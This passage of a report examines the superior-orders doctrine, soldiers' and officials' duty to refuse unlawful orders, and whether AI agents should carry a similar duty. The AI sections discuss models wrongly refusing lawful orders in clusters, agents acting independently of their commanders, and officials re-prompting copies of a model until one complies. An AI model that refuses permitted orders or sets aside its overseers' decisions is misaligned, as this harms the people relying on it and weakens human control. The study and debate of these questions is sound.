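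The directive mainly requires intent alignment, and it relies on the people around the weapon to ensure that their intentions are lawful. The rule that the weapon must stop or ask for help is a form of escalation, but an unlawful order doesn't trigger it. A weapon that worked as the directive requires would not stop a commander from deliberately targeting a village.

The directive also has gaps where AI agents are likely to work. It does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover Cyber SEAL Team Six or the AI adviser that passed on President Palmer's order. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that it is unclear where agents that plan operations would fit, even though AI already advises on steps before and after a weapon fires. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington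 think tank CSIS, would treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would bring many planning agents under the directive, but not necessarily hacking agents.

There is also no agreed meaning of "appropriate" judgement. US officials have said the term is deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. Britain uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which 42 states endorsed in September 2025, according to the Australian Army's education site The Cove. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that states disagreed sharply at talks in Geneva in March 2026 about whether to make human control a binding requirement.

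President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. That month, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops (Gallego, 2026). The deadline fell in early September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December.

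Congress may put some of the rules into statute. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require weapons to let people supervise and stop them, record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and comply with the law of war. It would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The records would help investigators find out what went wrong, and the compliance clause goes further towards law-following AI than the directive does. But the safeguards the draft lists all depend on a person stepping in, so they offer no protection if that person gave the unlawful order.

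## When must a soldier refuse an order?

A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that a person of ordinary sense and understanding would plainly see is illegal. A soldier who obeys such an order is guilty of the resulting crime and usually cannot rely on the superior-orders defence, the plea that he or she was only obeying a command. Courts developed this rule over the past century, mostly after massacres, and it covers fewer orders than is commonly thought.

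### The cases

On 27 June 1918 a German submarine sank the Canadian hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* off Ireland. The submarine's commander, Helmut Patzig, then surfaced and shelled the lifeboats to kill the witnesses. Of the 258 people on board, 24 survived. Patzig could not be found after the war, so in 1921 a German court in Leipzig tried two of his officers, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, who had kept watch during the shelling. They pleaded that they had obeyed their commander. German military law already punished subordinates who obeyed an order they knew involved a crime, and the judges thought that the two men must have known. They wrote that the rule against killing people in lifeboats "is simple and is universally known". Both officers were sentenced to four years in prison and escaped within months.

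A few weeks earlier the same court had acquitted Karl Neumann, who had torpedoed another hospital ship, the *Dover Castle*, in 1917. The German naval command had told its captains that the Allies were using hospital ships for military purposes and ordered attacks on them in certain waters. Neumann believed this, and the judges accepted that he could have thought the attack lawful. The verdicts differed because of what each man could have known.

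In 1945 the Allied governments set a stricter rule in the charter for the Nuremberg trials of German leaders. Under Article 8, a superior's order could reduce a defendant's punishment but never remove his responsibility. The tribunal softened this in its judgment by making the true test "whether moral choice was in fact possible". The United Nations' International Law Commission kept that condition when it restated the Nuremberg principles in 1950. The condition concerns the pressure on a soldier rather than whether he knew the order was unlawful, so it would help one who obeyed at gunpoint.

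The best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order comes from Israel. On 29 October 1956, on the eve of war with Egypt, the army brought forward the evening curfew in several Arab villages from nine o'clock to five. Border police officers told their men to shoot anyone outside after that. Many villagers were away at work and had not heard about the change. When someone asked what would happen to them, the battalion commander, Shmuel Malinki, replied with an Arabic phrase used of the dead, "may God have mercy on him". In the village of Kafr Qasim, the police shot about fifty people as they came home. In neighbouring villages, officers with the same order let people return home.

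A military court convicted eight men in 1958, all of whom were free by 1960. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a warning should fly "like a black flag" above a manifestly unlawful order. He meant an illegality that "pierces the eye and revolts the heart", not one that only a legal expert could detect.

The leading American case came from the village of My Lai in Vietnam. On 16 March 1968, soldiers of an American company entered the village expecting to find an enemy unit. They found mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 of them (Probasco and Jang, *Military AI*, 2025). Lieutenant William Calley, a platoon leader, testified that his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered him to kill everyone there. Medina denied it, and a court-martial acquitted him. The judge at Calley's trial told the jurors that even if Medina gave the order, it would not excuse Calley if he knew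 it was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. In 1971 the jurors convicted Calley of murdering 22 people.

Calley's lawyers argued on appeal that this test was unfair to soldiers of below-ordinary intelligence. They wanted an order to excuse a soldier unless its illegality would be obvious even to someone of the "commonest understanding". The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973 by two votes to one. It held that Calley would be guilty under either test, because even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known that he could not kill unresisting prisoners and infants. Calley spent about three and a half years in custody, mostly under house arrest.

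Hugh Thompson, an army helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers hiding in a bunker and argued with Calley, who told him to mind his own business. In an account that Probasco and Jang quote, Thompson then told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers while he got the villagers out. Other helicopters flew the villagers to safety, and Thompson's radio report helped bring about the order to stop the killing. The army gave him the Soldier's Medal thirty years later.

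Thompson had received no order to kill anyone and was not under Calley's command, although people often cite him as the model of a soldier who refused. He would have met the duty to refuse by holding his own fire and flying on. The men in Calley's platoon did have that duty, and a few of them refused to fire. Their refusal did not save the villagers, because others were willing to shoot.

### What the law says now

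Legal systems have treated the superior-orders plea in three ways. Before 1944 the British and American army manuals accepted it, so troops who broke the laws of war on orders would go unpunished and their commanders would be held responsible. The case for this rule is that armies depend on obedience, and that the officer who plans an operation knows more about it than the private who carries it out. But the rule lets every defendant blame a superior, until the blame reaches a head of state whom no court can try. Both countries dropped it in 1944, shortly before German defendants would have invoked it.

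The Nuremberg charter took the opposite position, that obedience never excuses. The United Nations tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda later did the same. This rule suits generals and ministers, who can hardly claim that they did not understand what they were doing. It looks harsh for a private, but it is less so in practice because prosecutors must still prove the knowledge or intent that the crime requires. A pilot who honestly believes that a hospital is a barracks, for example, does not intend to attack a hospital. The rule is harsh only for soldiers who know the facts but misunderstand the law.

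Most armies now use a compromise, under which an order excuses a soldier unless it was manifestly unlawful. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a superior's order relieves a person of responsibility only if the person had a legal obligation to obey, the person did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order "was not manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence can help only people accused of war crimes, and only when the order's illegality was not obvious.

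The United States has not joined that court, but its rule is similar. Under Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d), acting on orders is a defence to any offence unless the accused knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, military courts may also infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys it does so at his or her own peril. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

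Under the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, troops "must refuse to comply with clearly illegal orders to commit law of war violations" and must also refuse any order they know to be illegal. But they have no duty to screen orders for questionable points of legality, and they may presume an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary.

The manual's example of a clearly illegal order is one to fire on the shipwrecked, as in the *Llandovery Castle* case. In the first of the drug-boat strikes, American forces hit a vessel and later hit it again, killing two survivors who were clinging to the wreckage. The White House said that the admiral in command had acted lawfully to make sure the boat was destroyed. If the target was the men in the water, the order matched the manual's example almost exactly, but if it was the remains of the boat and its cargo, the order's legality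 was open to argument. Whether every sailor must refuse an order can therefore depend on how its target is described.

### Being allowed to refuse, having to refuse, and losing the defence

A soldier may be free to disobey an order, may be obliged to disobey it, or may have no excuse for obeying it. Discussions of the duty often confuse these three legal positions, but German law, which parliament rewrote after the Second World War, separates them. A German soldier commits no offence by disobeying an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. He must disobey if carrying out the order would be a crime. If he obeys anyway, he is guilty only if he recognised that it was a crime or this was obvious from the circumstances he knew.

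A German soldier who carries out an order whose criminality was well hidden breaches the duty to refuse but can still rely on the defence of superior orders. He can also lawfully refuse an order that involves no crime, such as one to humiliate a recruit. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* describes the American right to disobey as narrow, since it covers only clearly unlawful acts, and the German right as much wider.

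That comparison is right about the duty but understates the American permission to refuse. Under US military law, disobedience is an offence only if the order was lawful, so a soldier who refuses an unlawful order commits no crime, even if its illegality was far from clear. In practice the permission is narrow, because the soldier has to be right that the order is unlawful and finds out only when a military judge decides the question at the court-martial.

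The following table sets out the soldier's position under American law.

| The order | If the soldier refuses | If the soldier obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Guilty of disobedience | No offence |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | No offence, provided that the judge finds the order unlawful | Excused, unless the soldier knew it was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | No offence, and the soldier had a duty to refuse | Guilty of the crime that the order called for |

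A soldier who wilfully disobeys a commissioned officer's lawful command faces up to five years in prison, or death in time of war, while a soldier who obeys an order to murder a prisoner faces the penalty for murder. Lawyers call this the soldier's dilemma, but a soldier faces a serious risk both ways only when it is unclear whether an order is manifestly unlawful. When an order is merely doubtful, obeying is safer than refusing, because the law excuses an honest and reasonable mistake by a soldier who obeys but not by one who refuses. A soldier who thinks an order is probably illegal but is not sure therefore has a strong legal incentive to carry it out.

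The law favors obedience deliberately. An army whose members stopped to argue the legality of every order could not fight, and a mistaken refusal may get other soldiers killed. The legal scholar Mark Osiel argued in 1998 that the law goes too far in this direction, because many modern atrocities look legally ambiguous to the people taking part. He preferred a rule that would excuse obedience only when the soldier reasonably mistook the order for a lawful one. That would give soldiers a reason to ask questions, but it would also expose more of them to prosecution for misjudging matters on which lawyers disagree.

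### What the duty leaves out

The manifest test gives soldiers little guidance on doubtful orders beyond permitting them to obey. Australian law gives a little more. Walker-Munro explains in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that Australia's superior-orders defence protects someone who obeyed an unlawful order if they did not know, and could not reasonably be expected to know, that it was unlawful. Soldiers may presume that an order is lawful if nothing about it is clearly illegal and it falls within the superior's professional competence. But if an order is ambiguous, they must ask for clarification, and if none comes, they must act within the law of war. A soldier told to "deal with" a group of prisoners should ask what that means, and should not shoot them if nobody answers.

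The duty also depends on facts that the soldier may not have. An air crew given coordinates and a false description of the target would see nothing illegal in the order. Neumann's acquittal in 1921 shows that a false account from headquarters can protect everyone below it from conviction.

The duty to refuse has almost nothing to do with whether the war itself is legal. International law treats starting an aggressive war as a crime of leaders, and under the Rome Statute only someone able to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it. An ordinary soldier who obeys the laws of war commits no crime by fighting in an illegal war, and so has no duty to refuse.

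American soldiers also cannot safely refuse to deploy because they think a war or mission is illegal. In 1995 Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia, partly because he thought the mission unlawful. The military's highest court upheld his conviction in 2001. It ruled that the judge, not the jury, decides whether an order was lawful, and that the legality of the deployment was a political question the court-martial did not have to answer. In 2006 Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to go to Iraq because he believed the war was illegal, but the judge would not let him argue this at trial. The trial ended in a mistrial, and the army discharged him in 2009.

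German law again lets soldiers refuse more. During the Iraq war an army major, Florian Pfaff, refused to keep working on a military software project because his superiors could not assure him that it would not support the American invasion. A lower court demoted him. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the demotion and held that his constitutional freedom of conscience protected him, given the serious doubts about the war's legality. He had to show a real crisis of conscience, and the court did not find that his orders were manifestly criminal.

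The duty gives little guidance on orders that break the law without requiring a crime. An order to use soldiers for a job that Congress has given to civilians might be unconstitutional, but a soldier who carries it out may have committed no offence. The duty in the Law of War Manual covers only violations of the law of war, so such cases fall under the general principle that a soldier does not have to obey an unlawful order.

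### Civil servants and intelligence staff

A civilian official who disobeys an order can be dismissed, which is the usual penalty, but will not go to prison. Federal law also forbids agencies to punish an employee for refusing an order that would require breaking "a law, rule, or regulation".

The protection includes rules and regulations because of Timothy Rainey, a State Department official who lost his contract-supervision duties after refusing to make a contractor rehire a subcontractor. He said the order would have violated federal purchasing regulations. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the protection did not cover him because "law" meant only statutes. Congress added rules and regulations the next year.

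The protection still has a gap much like the one soldiers face. An employee who reports wrongdoing needs only a reasonable belief that the law has been broken. The clause on refusing orders has no such wording and covers an order that "would require" a violation, so an employee who is wrong about the law may have no protection. Employees also normally have to enforce the right after losing their jobs, through the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which rules on it. President Trump dismissed the special counsel and a board member in February 2025, and for several months that year the board had too few members to decide appeals. A February 2026 rule would move roughly 50,000 policy-related posts into a category whose holders cannot appeal a dismissal to the board.

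Executive Order 14215 further complicates refusal by making the president's view of the law controlling for federal employees. It cannot change what a statute requires or bind a court that later hears the case. But a manager can now tell a reluctant employee that the legal question is settled, and an employee without a lawyer may well believe it.

Intelligence staff, who are the most likely to receive secret unlawful orders, have the weakest right to refuse them. The law that protects civil servants from punishment for refusing unlawful orders does not apply to the CIA, the NSA, the FBI and several other intelligence agencies. Separate protections cover staff at these agencies who report wrongdoing through approved channels, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but none clearly covers someone who only refuses an order. An analyst who declines to run an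 illegal search therefore has stronger legal protection if he or she also reports it. Even then, the agency can revoke the analyst's security clearance, which the job requires, and since a 1988 Supreme Court decision courts have generally not reviewed whether such revocations were justified.

A civilian official can always resign, which may not stop an order but can make it public and harder to carry out. In February 2025 the Justice Department told Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. She refused and resigned, describing the plan as a bargain for the mayor's help with immigration enforcement. At least six other prosecutors also left before the department found people to sign the request. The judge dismissed the case in April, saying that the arrangement smacked of a bargain. He barred the department from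 reviving the charges, so it could no longer use them as leverage over the mayor.

### Do people refuse?

Most evidence about refusal comes from surveys that ask people what they would do. In June 2025 the political scientist Charli Carpenter and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops. Nine per cent said they would obey any order, and another 9 per cent did not know. About four in five accepted that they would have to disobey some orders. When asked for examples, 26 per cent mentioned harming civilians, by far the most common answer.

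The same researchers also reported a less reassuring result. When they asked troops whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 per cent said yes. The figure fell to 56 per cent among troops who had first thought and written about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. The reminder had a noticeable effect, but most of those who received it still said they would obey. Soldiers can evidently know that the duty exists without recognising an order to which it applies.

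A wartime survey was more discouraging. In 2006 an army mental health team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. Only 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Reporting a friend is in some ways harder than refusing an order, so these figures do not measure refusal directly, but they do show how much loyalty to a unit competes with the law.

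The historian Christopher Browning studied a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men that received orders in July 1942 to shoot the Jews of Józefów in Poland. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was visibly distressed and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to the task. About a dozen stepped forward. Others slipped away or asked for different duties once the shooting began, and Browning estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided it. The rest killed about 1,500 people. They could not claim that they had killed to save their own lives, because Trapp had told them that refusing would not cost them their lives.

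Fear of punishment generally seems to have been exaggerated. The historian David Kitterman collected 85 cases of Germans who refused to take part in killing civilians or prisoners during the war. He found no one the regime had executed for refusing, and more than half suffered no penalty. His sample is tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands who took part, and people who suffered for refusing may have left fewer records. But postwar defendants had a strong reason to produce an example of someone shot for refusing, and their lawyers did not find one.

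The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s suggest one reason so few refuse. Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In a well-known version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest level. When two actors posing as volunteers refused partway through, only 4 of 40 continued to the end. Later critics found that many participants suspected the shocks were not real, so the exact rates deserve little weight. The large difference between the two versions fits what happened in Józefów, where men watched to see what the others would do. It also suggests that an early refusal is valuable beyond the act itself, because it shows others that refusing is possible.

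At senior levels, refusal tends to look more like negotiation. In 2017 General John Hyten, who commanded the American nuclear forces, said that if the president ordered an illegal strike, he would tell the president it was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options. Hyten presented this as routine, but it depends on the president asking for legal options and not dismissing him for objecting.

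### The 2025 video and the case of Senator Kelly

On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the armed forces or the intelligence services released a 90-second video addressed to people still serving. They were Senators Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly and Representatives Jason Crow, Chris Deluzio, Maggie Goodlander and Chrissy Houlahan. They told viewers that they could refuse illegal orders, and then that they must. They named no order, but the strikes on drug boats were the obvious background. Two days later President Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!"

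Slotkin has since described the video as "simply restating the law", which is nearly right. The video correctly told troops that they may refuse any unlawful order, but their duty to refuse is narrower. The lawmakers also did not mention the inference that orders are lawful, or the risk of guessing wrong. Some critics in the military press called the message misguided because it gave no examples and left out the danger to anyone who acted on it. Such a vague reminder falls far short of sedition, and senior officers have given similar reminders in public.

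The Pentagon could act directly only against Kelly, a retired navy captain, because retired officers who draw military pay remain subject to military law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured him on 5 January 2026 and began proceedings that could reduce his retirement rank and therefore his pension. The censure letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Judge Leans to Mark Kelly Free-Speech Claim in Hegseth Fight*, accused him of undermining the chain of command and counselling disobedience. In a public statement, Hegseth went further, saying that Kelly had called lawful operations illegal and urged troops to refuse lawful orders. Hegseth was therefore assuming that the operations were lawful, which Kelly disputed.

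Kelly sued on 12 January. OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment* (2026) reported that a Washington grand jury declined in February to indict the six lawmakers. According to press accounts, the prosecutors did not persuade a single juror. Days later Judge Richard Leon ruled for Kelly, writing that the officials had "trampled on Senator Kelly's First Amendment freedoms". According to Courthouse News, he blocked the proceeding over Kelly's rank and froze the findings in the censure letter. The order lasts while the lawsuit continues, so it is not a final judgment.

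Leon's reasoning protects Kelly but does little for service members on active duty. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) explains that Hegseth had relied on the doctrine that service members have weaker free-speech rights because the armed forces need obedience and discipline. Leon refused to extend it to a retired officer who sits in the Senate, but said that Hegseth might have had an argument against an officer on active duty, according to The Washington Times (2026). The precedent for such a case is that of Howard Levy, an army doctor whom a court-martial convicted in 1967 for refusing to train Special Forces medics and for telling soldiers that they should refuse to fight in Vietnam. The judge gave him a chance to prove that the medics would take part in war crimes, but found his evidence insufficient. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction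 in 1974. A serving captain who repeated the lawmakers' script to a platoon today would be closer to Levy's position than to Kelly's.

The government appealed on 24 February. Protect Democracy's *Corrected Brief of Amici Curiae Former Service Secretaries, Retired Senior Military Officers* (2026) supported Kelly, as did a brief from the National Institute of Military Justice. The appeals judges seemed to favour him at the hearing on 7 May, according to the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. A ruling would matter to many people besides Kelly, because Leon's opinion does not bind other courts. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech*, that the appeal was a rare chance to settle whether the Pentagon can restrict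 what retired officers say.

The dispute also reached the House of Representatives in September, when Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth and accused him of using the Defense Department to retaliate against Kelly. Kelly said that six of the eight were about Hegseth following illegal orders from the president (Lynch, *Impeachment coup*). The House has since shelved the articles, Murray reported on 12 November (*Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on*, 2026). A week later the lawmakers held a press conference to mark the video's anniversary. Slotkin wrote that they stood behind the video and would not be intimidated (*It's been 1-year since we made a 90-second video*, 2026).

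## Does the soldier's duty carry over to an AI agent?

A soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders assumes a person who can tell right from wrong and can go to prison for choosing wrongly. An AI agent is not such a person, but some scholars and campaigners want it to refuse unlawful orders too. They argue that the duty exists to prevent atrocities and abuses of power, and that it does so by dividing the power to act among many people who can each refuse. Because AI agents may take over those people's work, and engineers can build agents that refuse, they argue that engineers should do so to preserve this check.

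Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the first half of this argument about autocrats in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that they still need people to carry out their orders and are limited by what those people will do. His main fear is that too few "fingers on the button" would be needed to operate a drone army. On 12 February he told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that constitutional protections in the armed forces depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders" (transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, 2026). Two weeks later, in an interview with CBS News, he imagined 10 million drones under one person or a small group and called for a conversation about "who is holding the button and who can say no" (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

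Amodei wants people to oversee drones, perhaps from outside the executive branch. He told CBS that he does not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle but thinks they are not yet reliable. He gave that interview hours after the Pentagon had declared his company a supply-chain risk, partly over this issue, so he had reason to defend his position. The idea that the machine itself should refuse orders comes from other writers.

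### What the duty is for

The courts that created the duty were deciding whether to punish particular men, such as the submarine officers who kept watch while their commander shelled lifeboats. They were not designing a constitutional safeguard. The duty checks people in power only when they give obviously criminal orders, and a leader trying to stay in office illegally could make much progress without giving one. He could order soldiers to guard a television station or close the road to a polling place. An AI agent with exactly the soldier's duty would carry out those orders. If the agent's duty is meant to prevent abuse of power, it has to be broader than the soldier's.

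Obedience can also prevent atrocities. Grimal and Pollard cite Article 44 of the Lieber Code, the rules the Union army issued in 1863. The article let an officer kill a soldier on the spot for disobeying an order to stop committing violence against civilians. The killing at My Lai ended after an order to stop. An agent that refuses to start a massacre should therefore still halt when its commanders tell it to, and a general disposition to act independently of them would make it more dangerous.

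### Counting the people who can say no

For more than a century, armies have needed fewer and fewer people to do a given amount of killing. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler places AI in this trend, after long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons, and argues that it intensifies an old moral problem without creating a new one. But crews still had to load the guns and fly the aircraft. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, quoted in Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), wrote that no emperor had ever commanded "such unswervingly dutiful actors or troops" as a programmer does.

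An army that replaces soldiers with copies of one AI model could lose much of its protection against unlawful orders, even if each copy is as likely to refuse as a soldier. Suppose that an unlawful order needs 100 people, that each of them refuses 5 per cent of the time, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Now suppose that 100 copies of one AI model do the work, and that they also refuse 5 per cent of the time but either all refuse or all comply. The order then goes through 95 per cent of the time, because the copies in effect make one decision instead of a hundred.

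Companies do deploy identical copies of a model. Amodei told Douthat that a deployed model has a fixed set of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so its copies are like "the same person". He offered this as a reassurance, since a developer who gets one copy right has got them all right, but it also means that every copy shares the same flaws.

Real cases would fall between these extremes. People in a unit watch one another, as the men did at Józefów. Suppose that nine times in ten the unit is in an obedient mood and each member has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. The tenth time, someone they respect has objected, and each member has a 41 per cent chance of refusing. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that nobody refuses rises to 33 per cent. The table compares this mixture with others that have the same average.

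| Who carries out the order | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 100 people who decide independently | 0.6% |
| 100 people who influence one another | 33% |
| 10 independent people and 90 copies of one model | 57% |
| Copies of five unrelated models | 77% |
| 100 copies of one model | 95% |

The figure for five models is optimistic because companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models probably share many mistakes. The figure for ten people and ninety copies may be the most relevant to the next few years. Judging by that figure, an army can lose most of this protection while it still has people at every important stage.

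These results depend heavily on the assumption that one refusal stops the order. At Józefów some of the men avoided the shooting, and the others carried it out anyway. If officers can replace anyone who refuses, and the order fails only when at least ten of the hundred refuse, independent people let it through 97 per cent of the time, which is slightly worse than the copies. Having many independent people helps most when each is hard to replace, as the officials who threatened to resign over the Stellar Wind surveillance programme were.

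A model may also refuse unlawful orders more often than a person does. A single model that refused 99.4 per cent of them would protect people as well as the hundred independent soldiers, and no army has trained its troops to refuse at anything near that rate. Correlated obedience is therefore a reason to demand very high reliability from each model and to use several models, but it does not prove that machines must be a worse safeguard.

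But an official can keep asking, and because a model's answer varies with the wording of the request, one copy may comply when others refuse. If a model refuses 95 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds is 99.4 per cent. One compliant copy may be all the official needs. Officials can also look for a willing human, as the Justice Department did when it wanted to drop the charges against the mayor of New York, but everyone who declines becomes a witness. A copy that declines may remember nothing, so nobody will know it refused unless someone keeps the logs.

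Shared errors can also make a whole force refuse lawful orders. When one soldier mistakes a lawful order for an illegal one, someone else carries it out, but when a model makes that mistake, every copy that receives the order is likely to make it too. If an army gives 500 lawful orders a day and its model wrongly refuses 1 per cent of them, five are not carried out each day. These failures would probably come in clusters, because the same unfamiliar vehicle or badly drafted rule would confuse every copy on a front at once. An enemy who found out what triggers a refusal could deliberately create those conditions. Grimal and Pollard compare a robot that rejects a mistaken order to the anti-stall system that corrects a pilot's error. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet.

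### Whether a machine can refuse

Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot "refuse an illegal order". In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, an essay for the University of Southern Denmark, Arthur Holland Michel points out that machines already refuse some instructions. A chatbot won't explain how to make mustard gas, and a weapon could decline to fire at a target surrounded by civilians. He calls it agentic refusal when a system rejects an instruction that conflicts with a higher goal. He also notes that Amnesty's objection implies a weapon able to refuse would be less of a problem.

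Some scholars doubt that an AI agent's refusal of an unlawful order is the same as a soldier's. Grimal and Pollard cite Tetyana Krupiy, who argues that disobeying an unlawful order takes agency and "nuanced reasoning". *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) takes the user's view, in which a machine that will not comply has disobeyed, however its engineers produced the behaviour. That view is good enough for villagers the machine has been ordered to shoot, but if the purpose of refusal is to divide power, it also matters who can switch it off.

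In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) consider AI systems as subordinates. They take it as generally agreed that such systems are not moral agents and cannot be held responsible for what they do, but argue that designers morally ought to build refusal into them anyway. They add that these limits usually bind only the user, since the designer can change them, and that users can often get round them. A soldier's duty is more robust because a general cannot remove it. A defence ministry that controlled its own model could order a version without the limits, so the agent's duty would last only as long as the ministry wanted, unless the law also bound the people who make the change.

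### Fear, conscience and punishment

An AI agent does not fear prison, and nobody owes it the fairness that leads the law to excuse a soldier's honest mistake. Agents can therefore be held to a stricter rule than soldiers, at least where time allows. But if an army rejects agents that refuse too often, their supplier has a commercial reason to train them to comply, which may have much the same effect on them as fear of a court-martial has on soldiers.

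A soldier also has a conscience, which is useful mainly where the law sets no limit. An agent doesn't need to feel horror to recognise that it must not shoot prisoners. But George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, once chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The shot would have been lawful, and an agent that cared only about legality would have taken it. Filler makes this objection to people who think machines will be more ethical than soldiers. He writes that a machine does not seek revenge but cannot recognise mercy either, and that its advocates mistake consistency for morality. He is right that morality involves more than obeying the law, but conscience can fail too, as it did when most of the policemen at Józefów took part in the shooting.

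Hernandez Delgado describes a related problem in more technical terms. An agent that aims only to satisfy the wording of a rule may do so in a way that defeats the rule's purpose. Aiming at the purpose instead requires moral judgement, which the agent's designers hoped the law would let them avoid. The wording and the purpose rarely conflict for the most obvious crimes, so this objection is weaker against the narrow duty that soldiers have than against the broader duty needed to stop a coup.

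Criminal responsibility does not carry over to an AI agent. A trial punishes the offender and teaches everyone else the rule. Developers can teach agents the rule by retraining a model after a bad decision, which changes every copy once they deploy the new version. No army can do this with its recruits. But retraining punishes nobody, and the families of those killed would see no one tried unless the law held the people behind the agent responsible.

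### Obvious to whom?

The "ordinary person" test sets a low standard because courts use it to decide whom to punish, and it would be harsh to convict a nineteen-year-old for missing something only a lawyer would notice. As Grimal and Pollard point out, the low standard makes little sense for an AI agent, which can hold the whole law of war in its memory.

Suppose an officer in occupied territory orders the transfer of 300 residents to the occupying country, whether or not they agree, because there is housing and work for them there. A private who doesn't know the law might think the order is kind. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids such deportations regardless of motive, and a military lawyer would recognise the violation at once. An AI agent asked to book the buses has the same legal knowledge as the lawyer, so it should refuse, even though a court might excuse the private.

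An AI agent is often in a worse position than a soldier to know the facts. An agent ordered to strike a lorry at certain coordinates may know all the rules of targeting but not that the lorry is delivering bread, which a soldier at the roadside can see. Headquarters could also deceive an agent with a false report more easily than it could deceive a person who is there. The agent won't always be at a disadvantage, because it may have satellite images, heat sensors and reports from other machines that no soldier could absorb in time. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous military system may have to act where communications are down, and faster than a commander can intervene. In that situation, the agent could not ask anyone for the facts it lacks.

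The best standard is probably whether a competent military lawyer who knew only what the agent knows would see at once that the order is unlawful. It would catch the deportation but miss the bread lorry, which no legal test could identify without better information about its contents.

Information from machines also affects the duty of human soldiers. Walker-Munro, whose work is sometimes relevant to arguments about disobedient robots, wrote about people who receive orders involving autonomous systems. He expects the duty to disobey to survive and to "mutate". If a system reports that a building is empty, an order to destroy it won't look unlawful to anyone who believes the report. He therefore wants soldiers and commanders to be able to check a system's output against other sources, such as troops on the ground, and warns that a system with a good record can still be wrong. When there is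 no time to check, the soldier's duty to disobey protects people in the building only if the system's report is correct.

Grimal and Pollard warn that programmers would build national differences in what soldiers may refuse into AI agents, and they argue against copying the soldier's duty without further scrutiny. A German agent might refuse an order to humiliate a recruit, while an American agent might carry it out. The constitution of the Democratic Republic of the Congo releases every state agent, civilian or military, from obeying an order that plainly violates human rights, public freedoms or morality. A programmer would have to decide whose morality that means. In a coalition, one ally's agents might refuse to do their part of an operation while another ally's agents went ahead.

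### Refusing, reporting and taking over

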